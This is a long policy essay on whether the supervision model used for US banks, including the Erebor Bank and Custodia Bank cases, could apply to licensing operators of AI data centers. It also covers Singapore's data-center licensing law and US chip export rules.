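# Bank chartering and continuous supervision as a model for licensing compute operators

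## Why banks are supervised after they are licensed, and who the compute operators are

A bank charter is the government permission that creates a bank and lets it do banking business. In the United States, nobody can open a bank without one. For as long as the bank exists, officials called examiners inspect it and report on its condition. They go through its loan files, question its managers, grade it and tell it what to fix. With most other business licences, an agency reviews the applicant, issues the permit and then mostly leaves the business alone unless someone complains.

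Governments could take either approach to compute operators, the companies that run large data centers of AI chips for themselves or for customers. A handful of these firms own most of the world's AI computing power. Whether bank-style supervision would suit them depends a good deal on why banks are supervised.

### Who supervises American banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a part of the Treasury created by the National Banking Act of 1863, grants federal charters to "national" banks and supervises them. State governments have examined banks since the early 1800s, and they still charter and supervise state banks. State banks with insured deposits also have a federal supervisor. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises those that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the rest. The FDIC also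 runs the insurance fund that repays depositors when a bank fails. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks, so a large banking group usually answers to more than one agency.

Bank examiners spend part of their time checking compliance with written rules, as workplace-safety and building inspectors do. More unusually, an examiner who thinks a bank is lending carelessly can press it to change even if it has broken no rule. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor, describes a constant back-and-forth between supervisors and banks, with dedicated teams monitoring each of the larger banks all year. He notes that most of what supervisors tell a bank has no binding legal force, but banks usually comply anyway.

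Banks comply partly because supervisors can compel or penalize them. Since 1966 the federal agencies have been able to order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, and in 1978 Congress added fines. A poor grade on the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5, also raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums. The early OCC's only legal remedy was to close a bank, and it could do so only if the bank had breached the statute. Closing a bank cut off credit to its town, so the Comptroller often let violations pass. Any regulator whose only real penalty is revoking a licence will face the same problem.

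### Why written rules are not enough

The government has two standard reasons to care whether a bank fails. Insured depositors have little reason to worry about what the bank does with their money, so they will keep funding a reckless one. Failures also spread, as they did in March 2023 when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank strained other banks. Policymakers still have to accept some risk of failure and decide how much is tolerable, because a bank that took no risk could hold only government bonds and would lend nothing to households or businesses.

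Tarullo argues that regulators cannot enforce that level as a rule, because nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing. He contrasts banks with factories, whose emissions the Environmental Protection Agency can measure and compare with the legal limit. A rule capping a bank's chance of failing at, say, 1% would be unenforceable, so regulators use proxies they can observe. The main one is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else bears them. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, based largely on its past performance, and the bank must hold capital in proportion.

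A proxy can fail to track what it stands for. Tarullo's best example is the credit line, a bank's promise to lend up to a set amount on request. Under the first international capital rules, credit lines of up to one year had a weight of zero, longer ones had a weight of 50%, and the minimum capital ratio was 8%. A bank therefore needed $4 million of capital to promise an ordinary company $100 million for thirteen months, but none to promise it for 364 days.

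Predictably, a large share of credit lines came to run for just under a year. The regulators had presumably chosen zero based on a mix of lines, from very short ones up to almost a year. Borrowers are more likely to draw on a line the longer it stays open, so once banks had bunched their lines just under the one-year limit, the real risk was higher than the rule assumed, even though every bank complied. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it.

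After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper, with an informal assurance that the bank will honor them. This is hearsay, but firmer evidence would be hard to get, because banks do not formally report uncommitted lines and someone has to be inside the bank to spot them.

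Two features of banking widen the gap between rule and risk. First, a bank's balance sheet is opaque. An outsider can see what share of its assets are commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now. Bad loans can look fine for years, until a downturn. Second, a bank can change its business very quickly, because its main input is money, which it can move into a new kind of lending faster than a manufacturer can retool. Supervisors would therefore learn little from a thorough review on opening day about the same bank two years later.

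Tarullo would still limit what examiners can demand. Where a rule exists, he thinks they should protect the trade-off behind it without quietly raising the requirement. He also doubts that supervision, as now organized, works reliably. The shortcomings at the banks that failed in 2023 had lasted for years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. The opacity that makes examiners necessary also makes it hard for their superiors, Congress or the public to judge their work. A government that copied the model for AI data centers would probably copy this weakness too. Bank supervision is also being scaled back, with the Federal Reserve planning in October 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

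### Who the compute operators are

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute providers" for firms that make computing power available for building and running AI. The term includes companies that provide it mainly to themselves, because otherwise an AI company could escape the rules by classing its own use as internal.

The biggest operators are the hyperscalers, the technology companies that lead the world in data centers. Among US firms, the term usually covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta are major cloud companies, which rent computing power to others. Neoclouds are newer and smaller. Gartner (2026) defines them as cloud providers built specifically for AI and other high-performance work, and expects them to have a fifth of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast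 to Approach $400B by 2031* lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale among the leaders. A few AI developers also run their own sites, most notably SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), which has the Colossus data centers in Memphis.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. These estimates draw on sources such as company filings and analysts' reports, and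 there is no public register of AI chips to check them against.

The companies best known for AI are often tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
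| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own |

Together the five frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest goes to uses such as recommender systems and smaller developers' models. A licence for compute operators would therefore cover a lot of activity unrelated to the most advanced AI, and it would reach OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through the companies they rent computing power from.

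It is not always clear which company is the compute operator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors or a data center's developer may own part of the chips it attributes to a technology company. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. A licensing law would have to specify which company in such a chain needs the licence.

The world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that proved right, the stock is now roughly 60 million. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. It also finds that the size of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year.

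The use of a site can also change quickly. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. An official who had approved the site in 2024 would have approved it for a company training its own models, and two years later would have found it rented out. Chips are more fungible than most industrial equipment, though less fungible than money.

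### What a licence would be for

Bank supervisors mainly worry that a bank will fail, whereas the worry about compute operators is mostly that someone else might misuse their chips or steal from their data centers.

One fear is that a customer nobody has properly identified will rent enough chips to train a model with dangerous capabilities. Heim and colleagues want operators to check who their customers are, record how much computing power each one uses, and cut off those who break the rules. Their US case study relied on Executive Order 14110, which was meant to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

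Theft is another risk. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. A developer that rents its chips depends on the operator for much of the physical and network security, however careful its own security policies are.

Some advanced chips reach users who are legally barred from having them. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Barred users can also rent chips over the internet. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* reports that US export rules now require data centers anywhere in the world to have a US licence for certain advanced chips if they give companies headquartered in China and some other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".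 An H100 scores a little under 16,000 on that measure, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, a very small number compared with fleets of millions.

For these harms, a compute operator is partly like Tarullo's factory and partly like his bank. Officials can count chips and meter electricity. Heim and colleagues think operators could probably also tell, from billing records and basic technical data they already hold, whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used. But operators cannot check what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Computing power is a proxy for danger, much as a bank's capital is for its safety.

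It could probably be evaded in the same ways. A customer facing a threshold has a reason to stay just below it, or to split one large job among several operators. The export rule, as Compute Forecast describes it, uses the words "aggregate" and "directly or indirectly", apparently to prevent this, but someone would still have to find the split jobs.

### Singapore's law, and the two options

As of December 2026, no government appears to license compute operators to prevent these harms, though a lack of reports is weak evidence that no country does. The US export rule applies to the chips and to particular customers, and an operator with no such customers does not need that permission to do business.

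Singapore has come close, though its aims are to keep digital services running and to save power. On October 7, 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill (Lee 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). A data center whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts of power must get a licence, and so must a cloud company that averages at least S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers cross the thresholds. Licensees must secure their services, plan for disasters and report serious incidents to the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. A separate licence, starting at 3 megawatts, covers energy efficiency. The reported duties do not extend to what customers train on the chips.

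The new regime is also not yet operating. Companies have until mid-2027 to obtain a licence, Singapore Law Watch reported when the bill was before parliament, and the government will settle the detailed requirements from 2027 onward.

Still, the law shows that a government can require Amazon, Microsoft or Google to hold a permit for running data centers. Such a permit could be a one-time licence or come with continuous supervision. Under a one-time licence, officials review an operator before it starts operating, and may look at its owners, security and procedures for checking customers. If satisfied, they grant permission and rarely scrutinize the operator routinely afterwards. Under continuous supervision, officials have the right to inspect the firm at any time and use their judgment about what to demand, including changes that no written rule mentions.

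Singapore's scheme falls between the two. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) provides for licence renewals, licence conditions, authorised officers and investigation officers. The draft summarized in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* would require data center licensees to file yearly compliance reports, and would let the regulator fine a firm up to S$1 million or 10% of its Singapore turnover, whichever is higher. This is much more oversight than a one-time permit, but checking yearly reports against written duties is still rule enforcement. It would have exposed a credit line that broke the one-year limit, but not any of those that ran for 364 days.

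Continuous supervision costs more per firm because it needs skilled people who stay with each one. The United States has some four thousand banks, while five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a small corps of examiners could in principle supervise most of it. The remaining 29%, which includes the neoclouds and many smaller owners, is harder to supervise, and a customer hoping to avoid questions might well go there first.

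## Getting a charter: Erebor Bank and conditional approval

Bank supervision starts with a review before the bank opens. Erebor Bank, which mainly serves technology companies, went through this review between June 2025 and February 2026. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, and Owen Rapaport, Erebor's chief executive, started the bank to win the sort of customers Silicon Valley Bank had before it collapsed. The two agencies that approved Erebor published their terms, so outsiders can follow most of the process.

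### From filing to opening

At least five people must apply together for a national charter. They submit a business plan, financial projections and details of who will own and run the bank. They also publish a notice, and the public normally has 30 days to comment. The OCC then considers whether the organisers know banking law, the managers have relevant experience, the capital is enough for the planned business, and the bank is likely to make money and operate safely.

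These are all matters of judgment. The OCC (2026) explained how it had judged each one when it refused a charter to bunq, a Dutch online bank, in August 2026. Bunq wanted to issue unsecured credit cards in the United States, but its proposed directors and managers had no experience with them. Its proposed chief executive planned to work part-time and spend most of the year abroad. The organisers gave shifting accounts of where the first $50 million of capital would come from. The OCC also compared the amount bunq planned to set aside for bad debts with the amounts set aside by other card banks it supervises, and did not find bunq's figure credible.

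Erebor had an easier time. It filed in June 2025, with investors planning to put in about $250 million, according to Blockworks' *OCC guidance paves way for Erebor’s crypto-bank ambitions*. On October 15 the OCC (2025) granted "preliminary conditional approval" and accepted eleven named people as organisers, directors or executives. The bank's paid-in capital at that stage was to be $100, provided as the founders' services, with the real money to follow under a binding commitment. The approval let the group set up a company and start preparing, but not do any banking. It would lapse if the group failed to raise its capital within 12 months or to open within 18, and the OCC could withdraw it sooner if circumstances changed.

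Erebor also needed deposit insurance, which the FDIC decides on separately under its own statutory factors, including the risk to the insurance fund. The FDIC approved Erebor's application on December 16, 2025, subject to sixteen conditions. Its decision is probably less independent of the chartering agency's than it looks. In American Banker's *FDIC approves Erebor Bank's deposit insurance application*, Michele Alt of the advisory firm Klaros Group says it would be "highly unusual" for the FDIC to turn down a bank that already had its chartering agency's approval. She assumes the two agencies cooperated on the review.

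The last check is the pre-opening examination, which a bank must request at least 60 days before it plans to open. By then the bank needs written policies on lending and money laundering, an outside auditor and a working security program. Erebor was building its core banking software from scratch, so the OCC demanded a full description of its systems, including a schematic. The FDIC wanted evidence that someone independent had validated the software. It also required deposit systems that could "immediately cease accepting, generating, and executing transactions", which would let the FDIC freeze the accounts if the bank failed.

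Banking Dive reported that Erebor received its final charter in February 2026 and opened that weekend with $635 million in capital. In Globes' *Erebor Bank CEO* (2026), Rapaport says that starting a US bank costs $100 million or more, and that $75 million to $80 million of that is needed to convince the regulator that the bank is not a risk.

### Limits on the first three years

The OCC's letter set three conditions that apply until Erebor has been open for three years. Under the first, the bank must give the OCC 60 days' written notice if it intends to "significantly deviate or change from its business plan or operations", and must then wait for the OCC to state in writing that it does not object. The condition also covers the bank's internal risk limits, including those meant to keep plenty of its assets easy to sell.

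The OCC must also clear every new director and senior executive before the bank appoints them. The letter specifically includes the chief information security officer and the officer responsible for money-laundering controls. Because the OCC imposed these conditions in writing, it can enforce them by order, as it would a law.

The remaining condition is a Tier 1 leverage ratio (core capital as a share of total assets) of at least 12%. Under the simplified rules Erebor chose, 9% would normally be enough to count as well capitalized. The FDIC set the same 12% floor and required at least $276 million in initial capital. If Erebor's capital falls below the regulatory minimum, it has three business days to call in extra money its investors have promised.

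Erebor's reported ratio cleared the floor easily. It was 38.81% in the second quarter of 2026, against a median of 10.45% for banks with assets of $1 billion to $10 billion, according to EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026). But the same page gives total assets of $4.7 billion and deposits of $4.1 billion, which leaves at most $0.6 billion of capital, or about 13% of assets. The two figures probably differ because the official ratio uses average assets over the quarter, and Erebor was growing so fast that its average was far below its closing figure. The ratio was technically correct, but as a proxy it made the bank look better capitalized than it was at the end of the quarter.

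Even so, a ratio has an advantage over a fixed sum, because the capital it requires rises with the size of the business. Rapaport said in December 2026 that Erebor had $10 billion in assets. At that size the 12% floor requires about $1.2 billion of capital, nearly twice what the bank opened with.

### How many applicants succeed

The yearly figures in the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) add up as follows. "De novo" means newly chartered.

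| Period | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 813 | 695 |
| 2000–2010 | 460 | 352 |
| 2011–2024 | 48 | 25 |
| 2025 to August 5, 2026 | 40 | 21 |

The number of refusals is harder to establish. For years the OCC encouraged weak applicants to withdraw, so the zeros in its "denied" column meant little, as Klaros Group pointed out. Bunq withdrew an earlier application after 301 days. Jonathan Gould, who now heads the OCC, said in a December 2025 speech that regulators used to signal that applications were unwelcome and would fail if not withdrawn (OCC, 2025). Since June 2026 the agency has planned to make every denial public (OCC, *Filing Decision Process*, 2026). It can still return an incomplete application without deciding on it.

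Within weeks, the OCC publicly turned down both bunq and Wise, a London-based payments company that wanted a trust bank. Seay (2026) reports that Wise's London shares fell by as much as 11% on the day of the announcement, which helps explain why agencies used to handle such cases privately.

In August 2026 the OCC (2026) said it had decided many applications within 120 days of receiving a complete file. By November it had a backlog and too few staff to clear it quickly, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026), so that pace may not last.

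### Whether Erebor had political help

Luckey and two of Erebor's backers, Peter Thiel and Joe Lonsdale, were major donors to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether Luckey's connections influenced the approval, according to *Entreprenörens nischbank går som tåget* (Stenlund, 2026). She will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee now that the Democrats have won control of Congress, so the question is likely to come up again.

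The OCC (2025) said when it announced the approval that it had applied "the same rigorous review and standards applied to all charter applications". The timing is weak evidence for or against favoritism. Erebor waited about four months, but so did VALT Bank, a small-business bank in Idaho that got conditional approval after 120 days, according to American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026*. Wise applied in the same month as Erebor and waited more than a year, but it had a compliance problem that Erebor did not. The OCC has sped up its reviews for many applicants, and Erebor was the first to benefit under Gould. Someone would have to compare the applicants' files to detect favoritism.

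The Treasury inspector general's audit staff are reviewing how the OCC granted charters in 2025 and 2026 and how it has overseen the banks since. The review follows questions from Senator Chuck Grassley about a charter for the Swiss bank UBS. Ennis (2026), in *UBS charter process to get a review*, reports that the findings are due in September 2027. Erebor will have been open for more than a year and a half by then.

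### Whether the review predicts later conduct

It is hard to test whether an entry review picks out the firms that will behave well. Rejected applicants never open, so nobody sees how they would have behaved. Erebor has been open for only ten months, and bad loans can take years to show.

Erebor's known record from those months is mixed. It has kept most of its deposits out of loans, consistent with its plan to stay highly liquid. Stenlund puts its lending at $1.2 billion and its deposits at more than $7 billion. It lost $10.5 million in the third quarter, which is not alarming for a new bank with this much capital.

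Other events would have been hard to foresee from an application. Erebor offered to convert customers' stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) into cash for free. It withdrew the offer after several months because trading firms had found a way to exploit it, according to The Information's *How Erebor Bank’s Sweet Stablecoin Deal Backfired*. The Information's *Luckey’s Erebor Bank Plots Syria Expansion* reports that the bank has also become an important financial link between the United States and Venezuela, and has told staff and some investors that it could expand into Syria. The OCC's approval letter had described a bank for technology companies and very rich users of virtual currencies. The OCC may well have agreed to the changes, but such discussions between a bank and the OCC are normally confidential.

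The OCC based its refusal of Wise on a different kind of evidence, the firm's record. Less than a month after Wise applied, its US subsidiary agreed to pay a $4.2 million penalty in a settlement with several states over alleged failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. The OCC treated this as a reason to doubt that the new bank would follow the law, according to Orrick's *OCC denies national trust bank charter application over alleged BSA/AML deficiencies* (2026). A firm's record is probably a better guide than its promises, though a brand-new company has no record to examine. When the agencies do approve a bank, their conditions require it to get approval for each change of plan for three years, which suggests that they don't think the initial review is enough.

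### The same steps for a new data center

A government could apply much of this process to a new data-center operator before its chips arrive, while changes to the building and network are still fairly cheap. Officials could vet anyone buying 10% or more of the company, as the OCC did with Erebor, along with the head of security and whoever will run the customer checks. The operator would state in its business plan how many chips the site will hold, who will use them, and whether those customers may rent them to others.

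The technical requirements carry over especially well. Officials could ask for a complete network diagram, then have an independent team try to break in. Just as the FDIC demands systems that can stop immediately, the operator would have to show in a live test that it can cut off a customer mid-job. The pre-opening examination could then take place with a small first batch of chips running.

Capital requirements suit compute operators poorly, because shareholders' money cannot bring back a stolen model. The first reviewers of data centers would also lack the comparisons that the OCC used against bunq. The OCC could tell whether a bank's loss forecast was out of line with its peers', but these reviewers would have no files on other operators' security or customer checks.

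The condition on changes of plan might be the most useful to copy. Colossus 1 was about two years old when xAI agreed to rent it out, so a three-year condition would still have applied. Sixty days' notice would have given officials time to ask who would control access to the site and how the new tenant's model weights would be protected.

However, an operator that tripled in size each year, roughly the recent pace of the largest sites, would be 27 times as large when its three years of early limits ended. Tying the limits to size would make more sense. Officials could cap the number of chips at first and raise the cap once examiners have seen that the security and customer checks work.

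### Operators already in business

A review for newcomers would miss the companies that matter most, the five US hyperscalers, which already run their data centers.

The simplest fix is a deadline for obtaining a licence, like Singapore's. But a deadline only works if the government is prepared to refuse someone, and shutting down Microsoft's data centers would cut off hospitals, banks and the government itself. Banking has a similar asymmetry, because refusing a newcomer disrupts far fewer people than closing a working bank. The OCC turned Wise away after a settlement over money-laundering controls, but it let United Texas Bank, which was already operating, switch to a national charter while under an order about the same subject. *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* (Sanneh, 2026) describes Warren's objections. The two banking cases also differ in other ways.

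A government could instead review only new computing capacity. Because the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, about two-thirds of the chips in place at the end of that year were less than a year old. If growth continued at that pace, a rule covering only new capacity would reach most of the world's AI computing power within a year, provided enough governments adopted it. Officials would decide whether Amazon may switch on another 100,000 chips, not whether it may operate at all, and they could plausibly say no. The rule would have to count chips rather than buildings, or companies would avoid review by adding chips at existing sites. It would also be much less effective if growth slowed.

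Officials would at least have better evidence about hyperscalers than the OCC had about Erebor, because hyperscalers have years of customer files, security incident records and complaints. Examiners could read these before approving a company's next expansion, and give them more weight than the company's plan.

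## What a charter gives in return: Custodia Bank and permission to import AI chips

A US bank charter is expensive to get, and examiners supervise the bank for as long as it operates. People still apply because the government gives banks several things that other companies cannot buy.

The best-known benefit of a charter is deposit insurance, which covers each depositor up to $250,000. The Federal Reserve makes emergency loans through its discount window to banks that need cash faster than they can sell assets. It also runs the systems that move money between banks. Banks are also exempt from some state laws. A national bank may charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate that its home state allows, which is why so many credit-card lenders are based in South Dakota and Delaware. Congress gave insured state banks the same right in 1980.

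Insurance and emergency loans expose the government to losses, so examiners are partly protecting the government's own money. Banks also need these privileges every day, so a regulator has as much leverage over a bank in its twentieth year as in its first. A one-time benefit, such as a building, would not have this effect.

### Custodia's charter without an account

Custodia Bank has a charter but few of the privileges that usually come with one. The Wyoming bank was founded in 2020 to serve digital-asset companies. Its special state charter bars it from lending and requires it to back every dollar of deposits with cash or similarly safe assets. To use the Federal Reserve's payment systems directly, it needed a "master account", which is a bank's own account at one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. It applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City for one in October 2020. Three months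 later, the Reserve Bank confirmed that Custodia was legally eligible and said there were "no showstoppers".

Only Wyoming supervised Custodia, so in August 2021 the bank volunteered for more oversight by applying to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have brought in federal examiners. A year later the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors published guidelines that sort applicants for accounts into three tiers. Federally insured banks are in Tier 1 and get the lightest review. Uninsured banks with a federal supervisor are in Tier 2. Custodia had neither federal insurance nor a federal supervisor, so it was in Tier 3.

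In January 2023 the Board rejected Custodia's membership application, and the Kansas City Reserve Bank refused it an account on the same day. The Reserve Bank objected to a business "narrowly focused on crypto-asset activities" and thought the risk too great without federal supervision or stronger controls, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2025). So the Federal Reserve had declined to send the examiners Custodia offered to accept, and their absence then counted against Custodia. The Board may have had good reasons to reject the membership application, which was not at issue in the case, but a government can exchange privileges for oversight only if it is willing to do the overseeing.

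### Why the courts upheld the refusal

Custodia argued in court that every eligible bank is entitled to an account, and that the Reserve Bank therefore had no right to judge Custodia's risks. It did not argue that the Reserve Bank had misjudged those risks, so the courts have never ruled on whether the refusal was sensible.

The case depended on three statutes. Under the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, a Reserve Bank "may receive" deposits from banks. The Monetary Control Act of 1980 provides that the services on the Federal Reserve's price list "shall be available" to banks outside the Federal Reserve System. A 2022 amendment requires the Board to publish a list of account requests, marking each as approved, rejected, pending or withdrawn.

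In October 2025 a divided panel of the Tenth Circuit ruled for the Federal Reserve. Judge David Ebel read "may" as giving Reserve Banks a choice. He reasoned that the words "shall be available" appear in pricing principles addressed to the Board, which does not decide on accounts, and that Congress would not have hidden such a large change there. He also noted that the 2022 list covers only eligible types of institution, so it would hardly need a "rejected" category if Reserve Banks had to accept every eligible institution.

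Judge Timothy Tymkovich disagreed. In March 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, with only three of ten judges in favor of rehearing, and he set out his reasons again in a dissent published with the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026). He reads the 1980 law as entitling eligible banks to the services, and therefore to an account, because the services require one. He thinks "rejected" could cover applicants that turn out to be ineligible.

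Tymkovich also relies on the history. Before 1980, only members of the Federal Reserve System could use most of its services, and they had to hold reserves with it. The 1980 law extended the reserve requirement to all banks and, in return, opened the payment services to all of them. On this view Congress had already settled the exchange, and a Reserve Bank cannot reopen it for one applicant. (The Federal Reserve cut the reserve requirement to zero in 2020, so banks now pay very little for their side of that deal.)

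Tymkovich's larger worry is who holds the power. A Reserve Bank that can refuse any state bank for its own reasons can in effect veto state charters. Reserve Bank presidents are chosen partly by boards that private banks help to elect, and he doubts that the Constitution allows people appointed this way so much unreviewable authority. The majority held that Custodia had raised the constitutional point too late.

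The Supreme Court declined to take the case on November 16, 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The journal belongs to the American Bankers Association, which had filed a brief supporting the Federal Reserve. The association's members already have master accounts, so they benefit if newcomers have trouble getting them.

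### How much the missing account matters

A bank without a master account can pay another bank to handle its transactions, or use a private network. In its request for a rehearing, Custodia Bank (2025) argued that refusing an account "all but sentences the bank to death", but Custodia had a stake in the case and was still in court almost four years after the refusal.

These substitutes are poor, though. Tymkovich points out that a partner bank can refuse or change its terms on a whim, that the Reserve Banks claim the right to end such partnerships at any time, and that their terms let a bank use Fedwire Funds, the main large-payment system, only through its own account. Wyoming chartered Custodia, but the Kansas City Reserve Bank was the more important licensor because it decided how useful the charter would be.

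The Federal Reserve may now offer banks like Custodia part of what they asked for. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) proposed a limited "payment account" for clearing and settling payments. Holders would get no emergency loans, no credit during the day and no interest, and their closing balances would be capped. They could use only the payment services that automatically block overdrafts. Orrick (2026) lists Fedwire Funds and the instant-payment service FedNow among these. FedACH, which handles batches of payments such as payroll, is excluded.

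Under these limits the Federal Reserve would never lend to the bank, so it would have less need to know how well the bank is run. A compute regulator could likewise apply lighter scrutiny to sites that are physically unable to train a large model.

The proposal would not entitle anyone to the new account either, because it leaves eligibility and the Reserve Banks' discretion unchanged. It would only set an expected 90-day timeline for reviewing requests from Tier 2 and Tier 3 banks. The Board has encouraged Reserve Banks to pause decisions on Tier 3 requests until December 31, 2026 at the latest. The White House separately asked the Federal Reserve whether uninsured banks and nonbank companies should get more direct access. The September 16 deadline passed with no answer made public, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026). As of early December,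 the Board does not appear to have adopted a final version of the account.

### Permission to receive American chips

Permission to receive American AI chips abroad is a compute operator's closest equivalent to a master account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, decides who gets that permission. An operator in the Gulf that cannot import Nvidia's chips has far worse alternatives, much as Custodia does without a master account.

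In 2024, exporters needed individual licences to ship advanced chips to many countries, including most of the Middle East. FR Tracker's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes a program, in effect since October 2, 2024, under which a data center could apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a "validated end user" and then receive chips without a new licence each time. In return, it had to tell BIS about its owners, its current and likely customers and its security, file reports, and let US officials inspect the site. This resembles the exchange in banking, where a charter brings privileges in return for supervision. The approval is valuable to an operator only while it wants new chips, but at present growth rates that gives BIS strong leverage.

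BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, was published in the last week of the Biden administration and would have extended the exchange to the whole world. Companies in 18 allied countries could have imported chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced a cap. The rule also split the validated-end-user program into "national" status, which covered sites in one country, and "universal" status, which let companies from the United States and certain allies build in many countries under a single authorization, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains.

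To hold universal status, a company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Approved operators also had to meet the government's strictest security standard for cloud services handling unclassified data, and report to BIS. Because the percentages applied to all of a company's computing power, BIS would have needed figures on Microsoft's chips in Iowa to approve its chips in India.

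This would have been a good test of what hyperscalers will accept in return for a privilege, but it never happened. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies and allied governments had protested, but their protests are weak evidence of whether operators would tolerate inspectors, because the rule also limited how many chips Nvidia could sell and where.

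Individual licences give a better hint of what operators will accept in return for chips. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had been licensed to ship advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, equivalent in computing power to 60,400 older A100s, after agreeing to what it called stringent safeguards. At least one hyperscaler will accept security conditions on a foreign site when it cannot get the chips otherwise.

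### The draft of March 2026 and the rule of November

In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a broader version that would have required permission for almost all exports of AI chips, including those to allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The requirements would have become stricter at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, with possible site inspections. For orders of 200,000 or more, officials considered asking the buyer's government to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, according to a document seen by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026).

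On March 13, about a week after the first reports of the draft, the White House budget office listed it as withdrawn and gave no reason (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to balance AI dominance against security.

The rule BIS eventually issued, on November 19, 2026, is narrower. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it formally removes most of the diffusion rule, which had gone unenforced for eighteen months. The new rule also contains the licence requirement mentioned earlier for data centers that serve Chinese companies. Linked data centers count together toward the requirement's threshold, and it also covers a site that starts serving Chinese companies after its chips arrive. Operators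 already serving these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

In that respect the rule resembles a bank's continuing duties more than a permit checked once at the border. However, it applies when a company has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and Morrison Foerster describes no routine inspections to find out what the company knows. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop buyers from evading existing chip controls by renting computers in third countries, a much narrower aim than supervising operators.

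The rule is also lenient toward the biggest operators. It newly requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States. The exporter, not the operator, has to report those shipments. Amazon can probably expand in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor needs, though it would still need one for many other places, including the Gulf.

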